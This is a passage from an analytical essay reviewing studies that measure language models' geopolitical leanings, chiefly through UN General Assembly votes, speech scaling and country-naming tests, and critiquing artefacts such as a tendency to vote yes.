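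*Word embeddings* are meant to fix this. A program processes a large amount of text and gives each word a list of numbers, so that words found in similar contexts, such as "atom" and "nuclear", get similar lists. The distance between two speeches is roughly how far the words of one would have to move to become the words of the other. This brings A and B together but does less to separate B from C, because "good" and "terrible" also turn up in similar contexts. Pomeroy and colleagues mention this clustering of opposites. When they used speeches as well as votes to predict military disputes between states from 1970 to 2000, the predictions improved very little. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the models that used speeches averaged 0.962 and the one that used votes alone scored 0.959.

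Gurciullo and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Detecting Policy Preferences and Dynamics in the UN General Debate*, examined whether countries' speeches correspond to their votes. They used Doc2vec to represent each speech as a list of 200 numbers. For every year from 1970 to 2014, they measured how similar each country's speech was to the American one and how often that country had voted the same way as the United States. Then they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 if the countries come in the same order on both, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

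Gurciullo and Mikhaylov found almost no relationship between how closely a country's speech resembled the American one and how often it voted with the United States. They plotted the coefficient year by year instead of giving one overall figure, and it was close to zero in most years. It was mildly negative in the Gorbachev years, when countries whose speeches resembled the American one tended, if anything, to vote with the United States less. They conclude that different things drive speeches and votes, and that speeches give no insight into voting.

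The second half of that conclusion goes too far because their measure, as they acknowledge, mixes subject, style and opinion. In 2013 Obama and Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, both spoke about settling the nuclear dispute by diplomacy. A measure of this kind would probably count that as similarity, and would have counted nearly as much if Rouhani had rejected Obama's offer entirely. So the test shows that resemblance between speeches doesn't predict voting, but leaves open whether the opinions in them do.

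### Asking a language model what a speech argues

Researchers can now estimate those opinions more directly by having a language model read the speech. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) give a model one sentence or tweet at a time, ask where the text stands on a specified scale from 0 to 100, and average the answers. They tested this on American senators' tweets, British manifestos and 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages. With the best models, the results correlated above 0.90 with experts' ratings, crowd workers' ratings or roll-call votes. The models could answer that a text had no political content, which kept irrelevant sentences out of the average.

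*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer set questions about each speech, one of them about support for a war in Iraq to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. For the 2002 General Debate, the results put the United States and Britain in favour, France against and Saudi Arabia neutral. A word count might well have put France's speech near the American one, because it also dwelt on force, the Security Council and weapons.

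Stance scores assigned by a language model do seem to track votes in the UN General Assembly. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (Yoel and Revolinsky, 2026) collects about 17,700 public remarks by US Secretaries of State since 1997 and uses a language model to code the stance towards each country mentioned as −1, 0 or +1. The model coded emotional tone separately, since tone and stance can differ. For example, a sentence condemning a warlord who blocks aid is negative in tone but supportive of the people who need the aid. The stance scores had a pooled correlation of 0.82 with countries' alignment with the United States in Assembly votes. The paper's explanation of the pooling is hard to follow, so I would put little weight on the exact number.

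It also differs from the 2017 test in measuring what American officials say about other countries, not what those countries say for themselves. Still, the contrast in results suggests that the earlier test found nothing largely because it measured resemblance instead of stance.

### Which record to compare a model with

If speech similarity and voting agreement are nearly unrelated for governments, a model's closeness to a government on one measure can't be inferred from its closeness on the other. A model's votes could be most like Brazil's while its speeches are most like Norway's. Anyone who claims that a model is "closest to" some government therefore has to specify whether the comparison used votes or speeches.

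Votes are a better measure of agreement than speeches, because a model can vote on the same text as the governments did, with the same three options. Unlike votes, speeches can show what a model emphasizes when nobody has set the subject, and where it stands on disputes that never reach a recorded vote, such as the one between Greece and Turkey in 1974. Averaging the vote and speech results into a single score would hide what the speeches add.

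### Could a model's text go on the same scale?

No published study appears to have placed a language model's own default text on a scale built from General Debate speeches. The closest work tests whether models can represent a position assigned to them. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) tells models how a named country voted and has them write the statement it would make in the Security Council. *ParliaBench* (2025) has them write British parliamentary speeches for an assigned party.

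An older experiment shows that a model can easily learn the style of these speeches without having a position. For *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2019) trained a small language model on 7,507 General Debate speeches in under 13 hours, for as little as $7.80. About 90% of the time, it produced coherent text on the Assembly's usual subjects. Given the words "climate change", it wrote an appeal from the Government of Mali. A scaling method would have assigned that passage a position, but the position would have come from whichever speeches the model imitated.

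The United Nations General Debate Corpus is openly searchable online, so today's chatbots have probably been trained on many of its speeches. A chatbot asked for a General Debate speech could produce an average of the ones it has seen, which would put it near the middle of the scale and make it look non-aligned.

Asking the model for an ordinary answer instead creates a different problem. Laver and colleagues warn that reference texts must use the same vocabulary, in the same context, as the texts to be scored. Cookery books can't serve as references for legislative speeches, and even party manifestos differ too much from speeches to do so. A chatbot's answer doesn't refer to "my delegation" or congratulate the Assembly's president, and it may be full of phrases like "critics argue". Wordscores would still give the answer a score despite these differences.

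A sound design would therefore compare stances and emphasis separately, and avoid raw word counts for both. It might go like this:

1. Choose about 40 disputes that were already under way before the model's training ended, and write a neutral question about each. Take the governments' speeches from a later session, so that the model can't have seen them.
2. Ask the model an open question about each dispute, without assigning it a country, and collect perhaps 20 answers to each.
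3. Remove the names of countries and leaders that would identify the speaker. Then have a second model, from another developer, code every speech and answer as for (+1), against (−1), neutral (0) or silent on each question. People should check a sample of the coding.
4. Separately, ask the model to write about 1,500 words on what matters most in world affairs, many times over. Compare the share of text it gives each subject with the shares in governments' speeches.

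Hiding the speaker matters because a model that can identify a speech as Russian may code it by Russia's reputation instead of its words. Using another developer's model as the coder lowers, but doesn't remove, the risk that the coder shares the tested model's slant and so codes it as neutral.

The stance codes are on the same −1 to 1 scale as votes, so the S-score can compare them. But governments stay silent on most disputes, and the treatment of silence can decide the result. Here is an invented example with five questions:

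| Question | Model | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | silent |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | silent |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | silent |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | silent | 1 |
| S with the model | | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

State C comes first only because it took a position on just two questions. If the researcher counted silence as neutrality, C would fall to 0.90 and tie with A. It would be better to leave silences out, require a minimum number of shared questions, and fill the gaps with earlier speeches by the same government.

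The method would have to pass some checks on texts whose positions are known before its ranking could be trusted. One is to rewrite real speeches in a chatbot's style without changing what they argue. If the codes change, the method is still measuring style. Another is to compare each government's speech with its speech from the year before. If France's two speeches are further apart than the model is from its ten nearest states, the method can't identify which of the ten is closest. Perry and Benoit estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling a speech's sentences, and the same procedure would show how much a state's position depends on a few sentences.

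Scoring General Debate speeches with a language model would cost little. Le Mens and Gallego paid $1.50 to have GPT-4 score 900 tweets. At that rate, placing all of the about 9,650 sentences in the 2014 General Debate on one scale would cost around $16. Human checking is much more expensive, since crowd workers' ratings of the same 900 tweets cost £1,626.

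## Where do models land when they vote on Assembly resolutions?

Chupilkin's voting test covers 5,555 contested resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in its regular sessions from 1946 to 2025. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, Russia was closest to three of the four models, and France was closest to the fourth, which is from a Chinese company. The United States was farthest from all four. The arithmetic looks sound, but the results are harder to interpret because the models differ enormously in how often they vote yes, and a habit of voting yes is enough to produce much of the pattern.

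### The test and its results

By December 2025 the Assembly had adopted 20,761 resolutions, most of them without a vote, according to the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2024). Chupilkin took the 5,620 from regular sessions that had a recorded vote and dropped the 65 on which every voting state chose the same option. One dissenting government was therefore enough to make a resolution "divisive". Even a resolution on International Coffee Day, adopted by 150 to 1 with one abstention (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2026), would have qualified, but the Assembly voted on it in March 2026, too late for the study.

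The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and "deepseek-chat", a name without a version number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Each model gave one answer per text. The positions and scores below are averages for 2001 to 2025, while the support rates cover the whole period.

| Model | Support | Ideal point | Nearest of the five (distance) | Distance from US | Highest S-score among the five |
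|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | −0.167 | Russia (0.248) | 2.411 | China (0.893) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 0.240 | Russia (0.182) | 2.005 | China (0.838) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | −0.025 | Russia (0.144) | 2.269 | China (0.850) |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 0.785 | France (0.408) | 1.459 | France (0.657) |

The models differed from each other when they didn't support a resolution. Claude mostly abstained (18.7% of all its votes) and rarely voted no. DeepSeek voted no on 44.8% of resolutions, more often than it voted yes. Its low support is unusual, since high support is common among governments too. Mexico voted yes on 92.6% of these resolutions, Indonesia on 91.4%, Brazil on 87.5%, China on 84.8% and India on 82.6%.

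For three of the models, the nearest government is China by S-score but Russia by ideal point. The government farthest from DeepSeek is China by S-score but the United States by ideal point.

Chupilkin repeated the analysis with the settings and data of the original ideal-point study, whose data stop at 2012. For 2001 to 2012, the distances from Russia were 0.304 for GPT-5, 0.204 for Claude and 0.140 for Gemini, and DeepSeek was 0.253 from France. So the ranking doesn't depend on the newer voting archive or on the automated matching of repeated texts. But the repeat analysis used the same model answers, so it couldn't show whether the models would have answered differently with another prompt or on another day.

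Separate runs of the estimation also agreed well for the recent period, passing the standard check in all 25 sessions since 2001 for three of the models and in 24 for DeepSeek. Agreement was worse for older sessions, especially for DeepSeek, whose runs passed in only 64 of 79. The older results are also odd because they show how a model from the 2020s votes on a text from 1950. On the older texts, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to China, and DeepSeek was again closest to France.

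### What would a program that always votes yes score?

Imagine a program that prints SUPPORT whatever the text. Its squared difference from a state is 0 when the state votes yes, 1 when it abstains and 4 when it votes no. The S-score formula then reduces to

S = 1 − (the state's share of abstentions) ÷ 4 − (the state's share of noes)

China didn't vote yes on 15.2% of the resolutions. A program that always votes yes, regardless of a resolution's content, would score 0.962 with China if those votes were all abstentions and 0.848 if they were all noes. GPT-5's score of 0.893 is inside that range, though the comparison is rough because China's yes share covers more years than GPT-5's score does. The program would still appear to agree closely with China, and more closely with Mexico, where it would score at least 0.926.

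GPT-5 votes almost exactly like this program. It chose something other than yes on 2.7% of the texts, which could change its overall S with a state that voted throughout by at most about 0.02 from the program's. Its best matches are Timor-Leste, Seychelles and Cabo Verde, all at about 0.98, but this is not evidence that GPT-5 shares their foreign policies. Its low agreement with the United States needs no special explanation either. The United States voted no on at least 2,104 of the 5,555 texts, or 38%, so the program could score at most 0.62 with it.

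As explained earlier, the ideal-point method can place a voter who supports every resolution near the middle of the scale, and Russia is near the middle too. The scale's midpoint, across all voters and sessions, is 0, and the published averages for the three models' positions and their distances from Russia are consistent only with a Russian average between about 0.06 and 0.08. In a comparison with just five states, three of them Western, "closest to Russia" therefore means little more than "near the middle". Chupilkin does not rank the other members by ideal point, and quite a few of them are probably closer to these models than Russia is.

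Frequent no votes can also make a model's S-scores misleading. A voter that ignored the text and answered at random at DeepSeek's rates (37.8% yes, 17.4% abstain, 44.8% no) would have an expected S with a state of 0.51 on resolutions where the state votes yes, 0.58 where it votes no, and 0.79 where it abstains. It would therefore seem closest to governments that abstain often, such as France, and farthest from those that nearly always vote yes, such as China. Among the permanent five, DeepSeek's S-score is also highest with France and lowest with China.

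Random answers could also account for DeepSeek's estimated ideal point of 0.785. On the invented resolution used earlier to explain the method, a state at 0.8 had a 38% chance of voting yes, 20% of abstaining and 42% of voting no. DeepSeek's overall rates are close to these, so a random voter with those rates would end up at about 0.8 if every resolution were like that one. Real resolutions vary a great deal and the match is partly luck, but a model can be placed near France without agreeing with it.

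### The resolutions that the United States opposed

Chupilkin also checked the votes directly, without an estimator. On 2,104 resolutions the United States voted no while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union before it) voted yes. GPT-5 supported 96.1% of these, which looks like a striking rejection of American policy until one asks how often it supported everything else. The paper doesn't print that figure, but its totals imply it:

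| Model | Support on the 2,104 | Support on the other 3,451 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | about 98% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | about 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4% | about 92% | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 36.1% | about 39% | 3 |

GPT-5 voted almost the same way on the resolutions Washington opposed as on the rest. So did DeepSeek, whose gap between the two sets is only about twice its standard error. Even that calculation treats every resolution as separate evidence, though many are near-copies of one another. Claude did vote differently on the two sets, mainly by abstaining more often on the resolutions Washington opposed. It abstained on 30% of those 2,104 resolutions and about 12% of the rest, and voted no on fewer than 5% of either set.

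The gaps in the table understate GPT-5's sensitivity, since a model that supports nearly everything has little room to vary. GPT-5 withheld support from 3.9% of the 2,104 texts and 1.9% of the others, a ratio of about two. Gemini's ratio is also about two, and Claude's is 2.4. By this measure, the three models are similarly sensitive to the content of these texts, though GPT-5 has a much stronger tendency to vote yes overall.

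All four models supported these texts less than they supported the rest. A model that sided with China and Russia against the United States on substance ought to do the opposite. This doesn't prove that the models favor American positions, because the texts the United States votes against may have more contentious wording. It would help to know how Brazil or Mexico voted on the same two sets.

### What were the models agreeing to?

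All four models supported a resolution on rural poverty (A/RES/79/225) that the Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 129 to 52, with one abstention. The resolution treats ending poverty as essential to sustainable development, and puts the number of people in multidimensional poverty at 1.1 billion, of whom 84% live in the countryside. Other provisions cover development aid, technology transfer and the international financial institutions. Chupilkin notes that the number of votes against suggests a bloc objecting to the accompanying provisions rather than the aim of ending poverty.

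All four also supported a text on preventing an arms race in outer space (A/RES/79/21), which passed 128 to 50 with 8 abstentions. It calls for verifiable, legally binding agreements. Its preamble, which a diplomat would probably notice first, welcomes a draft treaty that China and Russia had introduced.

The text on Palestinian self-determination (A/RES/79/163) is shorter and more general. It affirms the right of the Palestinian people to self-determination, including an independent state, and urges continued assistance to them. The vote was 172 to 7 with 8 abstentions, and every model again voted yes. Opponents object largely to what the text leaves out. UN Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias at the UN, argues in *2025 UNGA Resolutions on Israel vs. Rest of the World* that the resolution omits the Palestinians' obligation to dismantle terrorist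 infrastructure under the Road Map, a 2003 peace plan. It also argues that the text singles out Israel, because the same committee already adopts a resolution on every people's right to self-determination. A model told to judge only a proposal's content has little reason to consider an omission or another resolution it hasn't been shown.

The Assembly votes on this text repeatedly. In December 2025 it passed by 164 to 8 with 9 abstentions, according to *How Canada Voted 2025* by CJPME, a Canadian group that campaigns for Palestinian rights. A model that favours Palestinian self-determination will therefore add another disagreement with the United States each time the text returns, even though its position is the same.

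GPT-5, Claude and Gemini supported a resolution on natural resources in the occupied Palestinian territory and the Syrian Golan (A/RES/79/229), while DeepSeek abstained. The Assembly adopted it by 162 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. The resolution affirms Palestinian and Syrian rights over land, water and energy, demands that Israel stop exploiting these resources, and addresses settlements and restitution. Chupilkin suggests that models are less likely to support resolutions that assign specific blame and remedies than ones that state broad principles. That is plausible, but one abstention by DeepSeek, which abstains on one text in six, is weak evidence for it. Chupilkin's five examples also aren't typical of DeepSeek, which supported four of them but only 36% of the set they come from.

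Most of these resolutions combine a popular aim with disputed provisions for achieving it, and a one-word answer doesn't show how a model judged each part. Suppose all four models, if allowed a paragraph, would endorse the aim of the rural poverty resolution and question its financing clauses. GPT-5 might turn that mixed judgment into a yes, Claude into an abstention and DeepSeek into a no. Some of the differences between the models' votes would then come from how they reduce a mixed opinion to one word, not from differences of opinion.

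### Which texts reached the test?

The Assembly had adopted every resolution in the test by majority, so a model that votes yes on all of them agrees with most governments most of the time. The UN's published record, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025), covers only adopted resolutions, leaving out rejected drafts and votes on individual paragraphs. Chupilkin acknowledges that the study shows where models stand on adopted resolutions, not in world politics at large.

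The prompt also made it easy to guess that the resolution had been adopted. It described the text as a proposal but labeled it "official resolution text" and included its UN document symbol, which begins with A/RES for adopted resolutions. If models are less likely to reject language that an institution has already approved, as Chupilkin suggests they might be, those cues could have raised their support.

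The agenda also leans toward one subject. *Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2019*, a US State Department report, says that Israel-related issues account for about a quarter of the Assembly resolutions adopted with a vote, and that this significantly affects the agreement scores of countries that oppose them. These resolutions probably account for a substantial part of any model's distance from the United States.

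Chupilkin left out emergency special sessions because they don't fit the yearly time scale, so the comparison lacks some of the best-known votes. The Assembly passed its main resolutions on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in one of these sessions, including the March 2022 demand that Russia withdraw, which only five states opposed. Russia was most isolated on these votes. The comparison also leaves out the 2023 resolutions calling for a truce and then a ceasefire in Gaza, on which the United States was in a small minority, so the omission doesn't favour only one side.

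Averages over long periods can also hide recent changes. In April 2025 the United States and Russia were two of nine states that voted against a resolution on cooperation between the UN and the Council of Europe. The United States objected to its language on the war in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US votes against UN resolution over language on Russia's war*. A model that supported the resolution would have disagreed with both governments, and the vote would fall outside the set of 2,104.

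### A UN test that corrects for chance

A second voting study, *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025), gave four models short descriptions of 5,602 votes from 1946 to 2012 and compared their answers with the votes of 200 delegations, some from states that no longer exist. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often each voter votes yes. This avoids the always-yes problem, because a program that always voted yes would get a kappa of 0 with every government.

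Agreement was weak throughout. Gemini had the highest scores, but even with the delegations it matched best, they were mostly between 0.2 and 0.35. All four models agreed more with Latin American, West African and Central African delegations than with others. Gemini was the only model that disagreed with the United States, which came 181st of 200 in its ranking, while the other three agreed with it slightly. Gemini was also the only one that didn't disagree with China.

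Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only model that both studies certainly tested, so its result is the best evidence that a model's distance from the United States can remain after correcting for a tendency to vote yes. The DeepSeek result also has some support. If DeepSeek still disagrees with China after the correction, its low S-score with China may not be due entirely to its frequent no votes, although the two studies may have tested different versions of DeepSeek.

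The studies don't fully agree. In Chupilkin's data, Gemini was less willing to support texts when the United States opposed them, whereas Zhang and colleagues found it at odds with American votes overall. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues told each model it was "acting as the representative of a country", without naming the country. Answers given in that role aren't strictly a default position, and a model might imitate a typical UN delegation, which usually disagrees with the United States. The short descriptions may also have left more room for guessing than full texts would.

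### Do models lean the same way in national parliaments?

National parliaments are a useful comparison because many of their motions fail. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The eight main models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, were small or old by current standards, and the researchers added one specialised model each for Norwegian and Spanish. They showed the models only the operative clauses, to keep out persuasive preambles, and asked for a one-word vote. They conclude that models consistently lean to the centre-left and away from right-conservative parties.

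Their own agreement figures suggest that left-leaning views don't fully explain the models' votes. Five of the eight models agreed least with the Dutch VVD, a centre-right party that was in government throughout the period, rather than with either of the two far-right parties. Seven of the eight agreed more with BBB, a right-wing farmers' party that spent most of those years in opposition, than with D66, a progressive party in the governing coalition for most of the period, though a left-leaning voter should do the opposite. A voter who supported most motions would show this pattern if the opposition proposed most of them and the coalition voted them down.

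Similarly, most models in Norway agreed about 60 to 70% of the time with three left-wing and green parties that held no ministries in those years, but only 35 to 45% with Labour, a centre-left party that entered government in 2021. But two of the nine models in Norway agreed most with the Conservatives, and two of the nine in Spain agreed most with the far-right party Vox, which might reflect a tendency to vote against motions regardless of their content.

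Chen and colleagues checked whether rewording the instruction changed the results. Smaller models sometimes switched their votes, the GPT models rarely did, and the overall pattern held. This check can't rule out a general tendency to vote yes, because a model with that tendency would also vote yes on a reworded question. In a further test, they kept each motion the same and changed only the party named as its proposer. Several models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, became less willing to support a motion when told that a right-wing party had proposed it, which a general tendency to vote yes can't so easily explain.

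### How could a researcher separate agreement from assent?

The easiest control needs no new model answers. A researcher could add artificial voters to Chupilkin's data, one that always votes yes and others that vote at random at each model's rates, and then re-estimate every voter's position. Shuffling DeepSeek's 5,555 answers among the resolutions would test the same thing. If the shuffled answers still placed DeepSeek near France, its position would reflect how often it votes no, not which resolutions it votes against.

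Repeated runs would help most with DeepSeek. If it chose answers at random in its overall proportions, two runs would match on only about 37% of the texts, so a match rate of, say, 80% would mean that it was responding to their content. The same calculation gives 95% for GPT-5, so a high match rate on these texts would show almost nothing, and testing GPT-5 would require different ones.

One way to test whether a model leans towards yes or no is to reverse the question. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A model with no lean should say yes to one and no to the other, so its yeses to the two forms should total 3,394 across the 3,394 English items. Four of the models gave between 4,076 and 4,414, or 20 to 30% too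 many, while GPT-4o gave 3,335. Braun instead compares each form with a neutral two-option question and concludes that the models lean towards no, but the paired totals suggest that four of the five lean towards yes. DeepSeek's chat model wasn't tested, so its frequent noes remain unexplained.

Reversing a resolution takes more care than reversing a question about a contract. If the rewritten text called hunger acceptable, any model would reject it, and the researcher would learn nothing about the model's position on the dispute between governments. A better version would keep the shared aim and change only the disputed part, for instance by replacing a call for technology transfer with a statement that such transfers should stay voluntary. A model that supported both versions would be agreeing regardless of the position in the text. The researcher should also remove the document symbol and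 date, and vary the order of the three options, which was always support, abstain, oppose.

The Assembly has produced some reversed texts itself. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, counted 212 resolutions, 209 amendments and 79 separate paragraphs that failed in recorded votes between 1946 and 2021, and their *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* now runs to 2023. Many of the failed resolutions date from before 1970, when the Assembly had fewer members and different majorities. Amendments are probably more useful because each was a proposal to change a particular text. If GPT-5 supported both a resolution and an amendment meant to remove its main point, its support for the resolution would be weak evidence of agreement.

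Votes on individual paragraphs would show even more precisely what governments disagree about. In 2020 the First Committee, which handles disarmament, held recorded votes on 40 of the 71 drafts it adopted, and delegations asked for 80 separate votes, according to the United Nations' record of its report to the Assembly. In a separate vote, states take a position on one disputed passage apart from the aims around it. A researcher could give a model the whole draft, ask it to vote on the same passage, and check whether a model that voted yes on the draft also supports the disputed part.

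## Why do tests that name countries often find a Western lean?

Most models vote very differently from the United States on UN resolutions. Yet they often favour Western countries in a *country-naming test*, which asks a model to judge conduct or claims attributed to named countries. Part of this conflict is an artefact of how often the models vote yes. Most of the rest probably arises because the two kinds of test cover different disputes and ask their questions differently.

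Researchers ran several of these tests on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' voting study, which corrected for chance, the model agreed slightly with the United States. In other studies, it picked American accounts of history over Chinese ones four times out of five, voted no almost every time it played Russia's delegate, and called American foreign policy imperialist. Developers have since released successors to nearly all the models in these studies, so the numbers below are from an earlier generation.

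### The country or the account?

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events from 55 historical conflicts, such as the First Opium War and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each event involves two of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. The researchers prepared a neutral description of each event and an account from each side, drafting some of the texts with other language models. The tested model then had to say, three times per event, which account was correct, or answer that both were misleading or both equally correct.

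The American account of the Greek Civil War, for example, describes the United States helping to defend Greek democracy and stability against communism. The Soviet account describes a popular movement for self-determination and objects to outside interference.

The table gives results for the 14 events between the United States and China. The accounts had no labels in the first condition. In the second, the prompt stated which country each account came from, and in the third, it swapped those labels.

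| Model | American / Chinese account chosen, no labels | American / Chinese account chosen, correct labels | "Both misleading", correct labels | "Both misleading", swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% / 19% | 71% / 21% | 7% | 43% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% / 14% | 14% / 24% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% / 21% | 24% / 14% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% / 24% | 38% / 14% | 26% | 76% |

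Only two of the four models leaned strongly towards the American account, and one of those, the Russian model GigaChat-Max, chose American accounts over Soviet ones by 64% to 28%. Without labels, the most common answer from Qwen and Llama was that both accounts were equally correct. Fourteen events is a small sample, and three answers about the same event aren't independent evidence. The order of the accounts probably doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's lean. The American account seems to have come first in the pairing with China and second in those with Britain and the Soviet Union, and GPT-4o mini chose it at least three quarters of the time in all three.

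A model can choose the American account without favoring the United States. In the Greek example, the American text names a policy, the Truman Doctrine, and explains its purpose, while the Soviet text refers vaguely to "certain Western powers". A neutral reader might choose the American text because it is more specific.

The labels tested whether the country's name caused the lean. If it did, labelling the accounts should have strengthened the lean, but the American share fell in three of the four models. GigaChat's American share dropped from 71% to 14%, and 62% of its answers became "both equally correct". The effect also depended on the pair of countries. On events between Britain and the United States, labels raised GPT-4o mini's American share from 76% to 91%.

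With the labels swapped, GPT-4o mini chose one side 26% of the time and the other 31%. The paper doesn't make clear whether its "USA" column then counts the American text or the American label, but on either reading, neither the text nor the label alone explains this model's choices. If only the text had mattered, the model would have kept choosing the American text about 80% of the time, and if only the label had mattered, it would have chosen whichever text was labeled American about 70% of the time.

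Salnikov and colleagues suggest that swapping the labels may have confused the models. A simpler explanation is that many of the swapped prompts were wrong. The accounts often name their own country, so the swap presented a passage about the United States defending Greek democracy as the Soviet position. It is reasonable for a model to call such a pair misleading. The unlabelled condition also still contained these country names. A cleaner test would use accounts that fit either country, such as one of a coastguard ship ramming a fishing boat, and change only the country names.

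### Several verdicts on the United States

Changing the question can move the United States from near the bottom of a model's ranking to the top. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran three tests about the UN Security Council's five permanent members on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small, a French model.

One test asked four models which of two countries was the more irresponsible Security Council member, first in general and then for each of ten Council functions. Across the 44 combinations of model and question, Russia ranked first or second for irresponsibility in 43 and the United States in 32. Britain and France consistently ranked as the least irresponsible, so the models rated two Western powers favorably and the third unfavorably.

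This ranking partly matches the voting record. On the 66 drafts that the Council failed to adopt between 2013 and 2024, Russia voted no 32 times, the United States 27, Britain 16, France 15 and China 12. A no vote isn't necessarily irresponsible, but ranking the five by how often they oppose drafts would also put Russia and the United States at the top. China usually came out worse than Britain and France despite voting no the least, which the record doesn't explain, so its place is better evidence of a Western lean than Russia's.

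In the association test, each model ranked the five countries by how closely it associated them with each of 41 words common in Council resolutions, and explained the ranking. A country's score for a word is 3 minus its rank, with the sign reversed if the explanation is negative. When scores were averaged within seven groups of words, the United States scored above zero in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and group, Britain in all 28 and France in 21. Russia and China scored below zero in all 28.

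The formula gives two of the five countries a negative score in every ranking, because the ranks are worth +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. Suppose a model associates humanitarian aid most with the United States, then Britain, France, China and Russia, and explains this in approving terms. China gets −1 and Russia −2 even if the model wrote nothing critical about either. The test can show which countries the models connect with the Council's more favourable vocabulary, but Russia's and China's negative scores don't establish that the models are hostile to them.

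The remaining test told the model to act as each country's representative and vote on the 66 failed drafts. These are the votes for three of the countries, as yes–no–abstain, averaged over three runs:

| Role | Actual votes | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33–27–6 | 49–11–5 | 56–8–1 | 57–2–7 | 53–3–10 |
| Russia | 32–32–2 | 3–63–0 | 32–29–5 | 9–19–38 | 37–13–16 |
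| China | 33–12–21 | 7–46–12 | 48–8–10 | 29–0–37 | 43–1–22 |

Choi and colleagues count extra yes votes as a favourable bias, so by their measure every model favoured the United States, Britain and France. But asking a model to play an American delegate tests how it represents American policy, not which position it takes by default. Voting yes too often in that role misrepresents the United States without obviously flattering it, and may reflect a general tendency to vote yes. GPT-4o mini's portrayal of Russia does look like a caricature, since it voted no 63 times instead of 32. Llama's totals for Russia were almost exact, so not all models share this problem.

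In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 issues directly to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer. All nine models sided with Ukraine against Russia and with the Palestinians against Israel, and all nine answered yes when asked whether American foreign policy is imperialist.

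The models' unanimous answer about imperialism is less firm than it looks, because the question's wording favors a yes. Seven of the nine models changed their answer under at least one other method, such as reversing the question or adding an opposing argument. No model changed its answer that the Palestinians are oppressed.

### When the model has to choose

The same study shows how a test can make a near-tie look like a preference. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models sided with India and the ninth, o3-mini, took no clear side. But seven of those eight gave the opposite answer for at least one of the three wordings. On the war in Ukraine, only two of the nine models switched sides when the wording changed. A table of majority answers records "India" and "Ukraine" in the same way, even though the answers on Kashmir were nearly evenly split. The prompts also offered only the two countries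 as options, with no "neither".

Territorial disputes became a standard subject for such tests after *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 questions about 251 territories in 49 languages. A typical question asks whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. The instructions required GPT-4 to always pick one. When asked about the Golan Heights in both Hebrew and Arabic, it picked Israel but added that the territory is internationally recognised as Syrian. The scoring counts only the choice of Israel. "A territory of" can also refer to either control of the land or a right to it, so GPT-4 may have meant that Israel controls the Golan Heights. Across the whole set, Li and colleagues report no intrinsic lean towards the West.

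Surveys can force a choice less strictly. For *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether one approves of a leader's handling of the economy, and asked eight models about the leaders of 197 states. The models answered on a four-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, with no midpoint, and the researchers converted each answer to a score from −1 to +1.

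In English, all eight models rated the leaders of democracies higher than those of autocracies, by 0.14 to 0.24, or about a fifth to a third of one step on the original scale. The consistency across models suggests a real tendency, but it is small, and the scale has no midpoint, so a model that would otherwise give a neutral rating has to approve or disapprove slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 often refused to answer, and the averages leave out their refusals. A lean towards democracies is also not quite the same as a lean towards the West, because the democratic group includes countries such as Brazil and Ghana.

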